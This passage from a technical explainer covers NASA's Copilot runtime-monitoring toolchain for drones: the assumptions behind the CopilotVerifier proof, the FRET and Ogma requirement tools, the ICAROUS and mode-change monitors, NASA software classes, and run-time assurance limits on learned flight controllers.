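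The proof also depends on the correctness of Clang, Crucible, the solver and CopilotTheorem's account of what Copilot programs mean. Scott and colleagues say they have no robust way to test that account beyond careful engineering and comparison with the interpreter.

CopilotVerifier checks code that Clang has compiled with optimisation switched off. At higher optimisation levels, Clang rearranges the program, for example by turning a one-element array into an ordinary variable, and the tool can no longer match buffers to streams. Engineers may still optimise the version they install on the aircraft, but they then rely on the compiler to preserve its behaviour. Pike and colleagues cite research at the University of Utah that found hundreds of bugs in C compilers, including Clang.

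The proof also does not cover the handlers, which it assumes are free of memory errors and do not modify the monitor's data. A handler that wrote past the end of one of its arrays could corrupt the thermostat's buffer, and the monitor would then average the wrong numbers even though its 49 goals had been proved.

A safety auditor would struggle to judge the proof from raw solver queries, so CopilotVerifier can print each goal with an English description, its formula and the query sent to the solver. Scott and colleagues sketch how this output could form a diagram leading from "the C program follows the specification" down to individual queries, with the assumptions marked. They were still working out what auditors would accept.

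### Vélus and the cost of proving a whole compiler

Vélus, a compiler for Lustre, offers a stronger guarantee than CopilotVerifier. Its developers proved once that the compiler is correct for every program it accepts. They used Coq, a system in which people write proofs and the computer checks each step, and built on CompCert, a C compiler already proved correct in Coq. The proof covers the whole translation from Lustre to assembly code, the readable form of what the processor runs, so it doesn't depend on Clang. Coq also supports kinds of reasoning about decimal arithmetic that CopilotVerifier doesn't.

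Scott and colleagues chose translation validation because NASA already used the Copilot compiler and they had little time or money. Adapting Vélus would have meant handling features of Lustre that Copilot lacks, and writing a new verified compiler would have taken considerable resources. CompCert took several engineer-years. CompCert could still help with the last stage, from C to machine code. It did not support many of their users' processors when the Copilot developers experimented with it, but it has since added several, and they plan to try again.

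AI has weakened the argument that verifying a compiler takes too much work. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used an AI coding agent to prove the correctness of one stage of CertiCoq, another compiler verified in Coq (now called Rocq). The agent produced about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours, with human guidance but no human-written proofs. Experts had taken several months to prove a closely related stage correct.

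The agent had that earlier proof as a template, and its own proof covers only programs that finish. A Copilot monitor is meant to run indefinitely, although each call of `step` finishes. Vélus, a verified compiler for Lustre, might serve as the template for a verified Copilot compiler, since the two languages have such similar cores.

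## Releases, NASA's software rules and use on autonomous aircraft

CopilotVerifier checks each monitor separately, so the developers can change the Copilot compiler, which they do often, without redoing a proof about all of it. *copilot-language* (Dedden, Pike and colleagues, 2026), the catalogue page for the core library, lists 52 versions up to 4.8. The first ten run from 0.1 to 0.9.1, and the numbering then jumps to 2.1.1. *Copilot 3* (Perez and colleagues, 2020) describes the rewritten language. Version 3.11 came out in September 2022, when Perez wrote that a branch of NASA Langley was using Copilot to monitor drone test flights. Version 4.0 reached Debian, a Linux distribution, in September 2024. The team now publishes a release every two months, partly to show that the project is reliable. Version 4.8 appeared on 8 July 2026. Debian's *haskell-copilot* page records the arrival of 4.8.1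 on 28 September and lists 4.8.2 as available from 11 November.

NASA runs the project. Perez, who works at Ames for the contractor KBR, maintains the packages and publishes the releases. Galois staff contribute to CopilotVerifier and to a second back end, which generates monitors for FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In slides from 2024, Ryan Scott of Galois points out that many critical systems already run on FPGAs, and that a monitor should be separate from the code it checks so that one fault cannot disable both. The back end translates Copilot into Bluespec, a hardware language. A test suite compares the result with the original specification, but CopilotVerifier covers only C, so there is weaker evidence that a monitor on an FPGA matches its specification. In 2024 the back end also did not support sines, cosines or logarithms. According to Perez,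 Galois contributors were still fixing corner cases in it for the January 2026 release.

### Class D tools and Class C monitors

NASA's software engineering rules, NPR 7150.2, divide software into classes by how critical it is. Copilot follows the rules for Class D, which covers research and technology software. The stricter Class C includes mission support software and software for aeronautic vehicles.

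According to Scott and colleagues, a change to Copilot under these rules starts with an issue, which the team confirms and schedules before anyone writes a solution. For a bug, the developer supplies a script that reproduces the fault and later shows that it is gone. For the `signum` bug, a short monitor that takes the sign of 0 would be enough. Developers must document each change to the code and link it to its issue so that an auditor can find the reason for it. Outside contributors follow the same process and sign a licence agreement.

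The rules also require a software plan, a coding standard, written requirements and a design description, among other documents. Goodloe and colleagues say the team could not have succeeded without a full-time development lead and a contractor to work on documentation. Getting NASA's permission to release the code as open source took almost 18 more months and involved security reviews, licence checks and signatures from everyone who had worked on it.

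The team accepted this burden because NASA engineers had asked whether Copilot could protect drone flights from unsafe mode changes and from coming too close to other aircraft. Monitors for those purposes count as critical flight software. They need approval from NASA's safety officials and must meet Class C, even though the framework that generates them need only meet Class D. This arrangement makes sense only if each monitor has its own evidence, which CopilotVerifier helps provide. Scott and colleagues report that Copilot-generated code has supported Class C missions. Goodloe, Munoz and Perez say in *Formal Methods for Space at NASA Langley* that monitors classified as mission support software have flown on NASA flights.

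In their talk abstract, Goodloe and colleagues write about certifying the monitors as safety-critical flight software, by which they mean approval under NASA's own rules. Software on an airliner would still have to satisfy civil aviation authorities under standards such as DO-178.

### From an English requirement to a flight application

Engineers usually write requirements in English, and someone has to translate them into Copilot. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) follows one requirement through NASA's tools. The requirement is that a drone in flight must stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from an intruder aircraft.

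The paper also accidentally shows why English is risky here. It introduces the drone's separation settings as 250 feet horizontally *and* 50 feet vertically. With "and", a drone at the same altitude as an aircraft a mile away would break the rule, but it would not with "or".

NASA's requirements tool FRET reduces this ambiguity by making the author write in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. Each requirement has up to six fields:

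| Field | Content for this requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | In flight mode |
| Condition | None |
| Component | The aircraft |
| Shall | Shall |
| Timing | Always |
| Response | Satisfy: horizontal distance > 250 or vertical distance > 50 |

FRET displays an explanation and a diagram of when the requirement applies, so its author can notice mistakes. In this example, "> 250" excludes a separation of exactly 250 feet, which "at least 250 feet" allows. The difference hardly matters for aircraft separation, but no later tool in the chain would correct it.

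FRET then translates the requirement into temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. Ogma, another NASA tool, reads the file that FRET exports and writes a Copilot specification, in which the names from the requirement become `extern` streams. In simplified form, the property looks like this:

`separated = horizontal > 250 || vertical > 50`

`safe = alwaysBeen (not flight || separated)`

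The monitor calls the handler whenever `safe` is false. Some invented distances, all in flight, show the effect of `alwaysBeen`:

| Tick | Horizontal (ft) | Vertical (ft) | `separated` | `safe` | Handler called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20 | true | true | no |
| 2 | 240 | 40 | false | false | yes |
| 3 | 300 | 40 | true | false | yes |

At the third tick the aircraft are far enough apart again, but the alarm continues because the property failed at an earlier tick. This is useful for logging whether the flight ever broke the rule. A handler that takes evasive action would instead need a signal that shows whether the danger is still present, which leaving out `alwaysBeen` would provide.

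Copilot compiles the specification to C, and Ogma writes the code that connects the C to the rest of the vehicle. Ogma supports three frameworks: Core Flight System, which NASA used on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter; ROS 2, which is common in robotics; and F Prime, which ran on the Ingenuity helicopter on Mars. Those missions did not necessarily use Copilot. In Core Flight System, applications exchange messages over a shared software bus. The application that Ogma generates subscribes to the messages it needs, passes the data to the monitor and handles any violation, for instance by publishing a warning on the bus.

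Goodloe and colleagues built Ogma because mistakes in handwritten connecting code could make a whole mission fail. Running the monitor as a separate application also avoids modifying the monitored software, as Copilot's original designers wanted. But the monitor can read only the data that other applications publish, so engineers who want to check a component's internal state still have to modify that component. CopilotVerifier's proof extends only to the monitor's C code, so it would not catch an error in Ogma's wrapper that sent the monitor the wrong variable.

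*Runtime Verification with Ogma* (Perez, 2023) describes two tests of the whole chain. In one, a monitor checked a flight in the X-Plane simulator and showed violations on screen. In the other, C code from two control-system models ran on random inputs while Copilot monitors checked for broken requirements. The violations agreed with earlier results from model checkers, which search a system's possible states exhaustively. The monitors took seconds to find violations in cases where the model checkers had run out of time. This is a good use of monitors before flight, but a run without violations would prove much less than a completed model check because random inputs can miss a fault.

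### Monitoring ICAROUS

Dutle and colleagues wanted to use Copilot monitors with ICAROUS, NASA's software for flying drones beyond the operator's sight without constant supervision. ICAROUS plans paths, keeps the aircraft inside permitted areas and avoids other traffic. When one of its applications detects a conflict, another computes a manoeuvre, and the mission resumes once the conflict is over. A Copilot monitor would check from outside ICAROUS whether the aircraft had stayed within its requirements.

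Some of the requirements were already implicit in the settings. If an operator sets a maximum altitude, for example, the aircraft should never exceed it, so the team planned to generate that requirement from the setting automatically. First they had to list every mode and signal in ICAROUS with its data type, because FRET accepts any variable name, but a monitor can use only names that correspond to something the aircraft reports.

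Changing a requirement was harder because engineers normally install ICAROUS once and change only its settings between flights, whereas a new requirement means new C code and a new installation. Dutle and colleagues suggested monitors with adjustable parameters as a partial solution. The later "well clear" monitor by Scott and colleagues works this way, reading its distance and time thresholds from outside variables. An operator could change a distance from 250 feet to 300 without generating new code, but would still need new code to add a new kind of rule.

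The 2020 paper describes work in progress and reports no flights with these monitors. The translation from FRETISH to temporal logic still relied on systematic testing up to a limited length, and a proof was under way. If a monitor detected a violation, the plan was to alert the operator, who could then bring the aircraft back to a safe state. This plan poorly suits software meant to fly without constant human attention, because the operator may need time to understand the situation before acting.

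### Warning before a mode change

Scott and colleagues worked with a team at NASA Langley to write properties of a drone's flight software in Copilot and turn them into a Core Flight System application. This monitor flew, and it used information from the drone's other components to warn of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

This property suits Copilot because software can publish both the mode and the GPS status, and the rule connecting them is short. To warn in advance, the monitor also needs a sign that the mode is about to change, such as a request for the new mode. If it received only the current mode, it would report the problem after the autopilot had taken over.

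The team supported its case for flying the monitor with this evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The C code does what the specification says | A proof from CopilotVerifier |
| Time and memory use stay within bounds | Randomised tests and tools that measure memory use |
| The monitor does not crash or raise exceptions | Randomised tests |

Only the first claim rests on a proof. Tests can show the longest time a step took, but a rarer combination of inputs or a processor delay might make another step take longer. The generated code has a simple structure, so a much longer step is unlikely, but an engineer working on a hard real-time system would still want to know how much spare time the schedule has.

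Scott and colleagues do not say how many flights the monitor made, how often it gave a warning or whether any warnings were false. Their account is good evidence that a Copilot monitor can pass NASA's review and fly on a drone, but it does not show how much safer the monitor made the drone.

### Limiting what a learned component can do

Scott and colleagues give machine learning as one reason for wanting monitors. Engineers traditionally assure flight software by writing detailed requirements, tracing the code to them and testing it against them. A neural network's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training, so it has no line of code for a requirement such as "do not descend towards a building". Schirmer, Torens and colleagues therefore treat such networks as black boxes in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*.

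Run-time assurance limits what the network can do to the aircraft without proving the network correct. The network flies while a simple monitor checks that the aircraft stays within limits engineers have judged safe. If the aircraft is about to cross one of those limits, control passes to a simpler backup. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs and tests on the monitor, the switch and the backup, all of which may be far smaller than the network. Goodloe and colleagues trace runtime verification partly to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which paired a complex controller with a simple, trusted one in the same way.

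*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, sets out an architecture of this kind for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards. ASTM presents it as an alternative to assurance at design time. The standard's catalogue keywords include deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, and ASTM's 2026 collection still uses the 2021 edition.

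Regulators are interested in this approach but have not settled on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists runtime assurance in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety as one way to make AI safe in aircraft. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. The FAA, as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics, worries that adaptation could weaken a system's original safety profile. A fixed limit on altitude or distance has an advantage here because it applies no matter how much the network changes.

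Other work tries to assure the learned component itself. NASA (2024) published a collection of the evidence that such components would need. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, were preparing development guidelines for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, and hoped to publish them in June 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these functions with confidence. A month later, FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) set out a structured safety argument for a machine learning system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. The report states that it is not FAA policy.

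Copilot could supply the monitor in such an architecture, but the published accounts of its flights cover airspeed, radio messages and mode changes, not learned components. DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped to fund Copilot through its Assured Autonomy programme, but the only example on the programme's Copilot page is a home heating system.

### Why a simple monitor may not be enough

A monitor can check only what it can express in terms of the signals it receives. With an altimeter, it can easily check that the aircraft stays below 400 feet. Checking that the camera system has correctly recognised the runway is harder, because no signal on the aircraft gives the runway's true position. An engineer can compare the camera's estimate with a GPS position and a map, which would catch a large disagreement but not a vehicle on the runway that the camera system had failed to detect.

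The signals may also be wrong. The Langley monitor depended on other components for its information, so if a GPS receiver reported a good signal but gave a false position, a rule about missing GPS would not trigger. The blocked pitot tubes in the 2011 tests caused a similar problem, because healthy processors agreed on a wrong airspeed. Independent sensors help, but the learned controller and its monitor can both go wrong if they read the same faulty sensor.

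Timing is easier to calculate. Suppose a learned controller must keep a drone below 400 feet and the drone can climb at 10 feet per second. The monitor samples once a second, and the backup needs three seconds to stop the climb. In the worst case, the drone crosses the monitor's threshold just after a sample, so it can climb for four more seconds and gain up to 40 feet. The threshold has to be 360 feet or lower. If the altimeter can read 20 feet too low, the threshold has to be 340 feet or lower. Each allowance takes away airspace that the drone could have used safely and makes unnecessary interventions more likely. A monitor that waits for an actual violation, as in the ICAROUS separation example, has no margin.

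On an autonomous aircraft, the handler that steers the system to a safe state may take more work than the rest of the monitor. Stopping a climb is fairly simple, but a drone that has lost GPS over a town cannot rely on GPS to fly home, and landing where it is may endanger people below. According to the scope of F3269 published by the AI Standards Hub, the components of a run-time assurance system must meet the assurance level required by the safety assessment, so the handler is not exempt. Goodloe and colleagues include creating this handler as a single item on their checklist for engineers.
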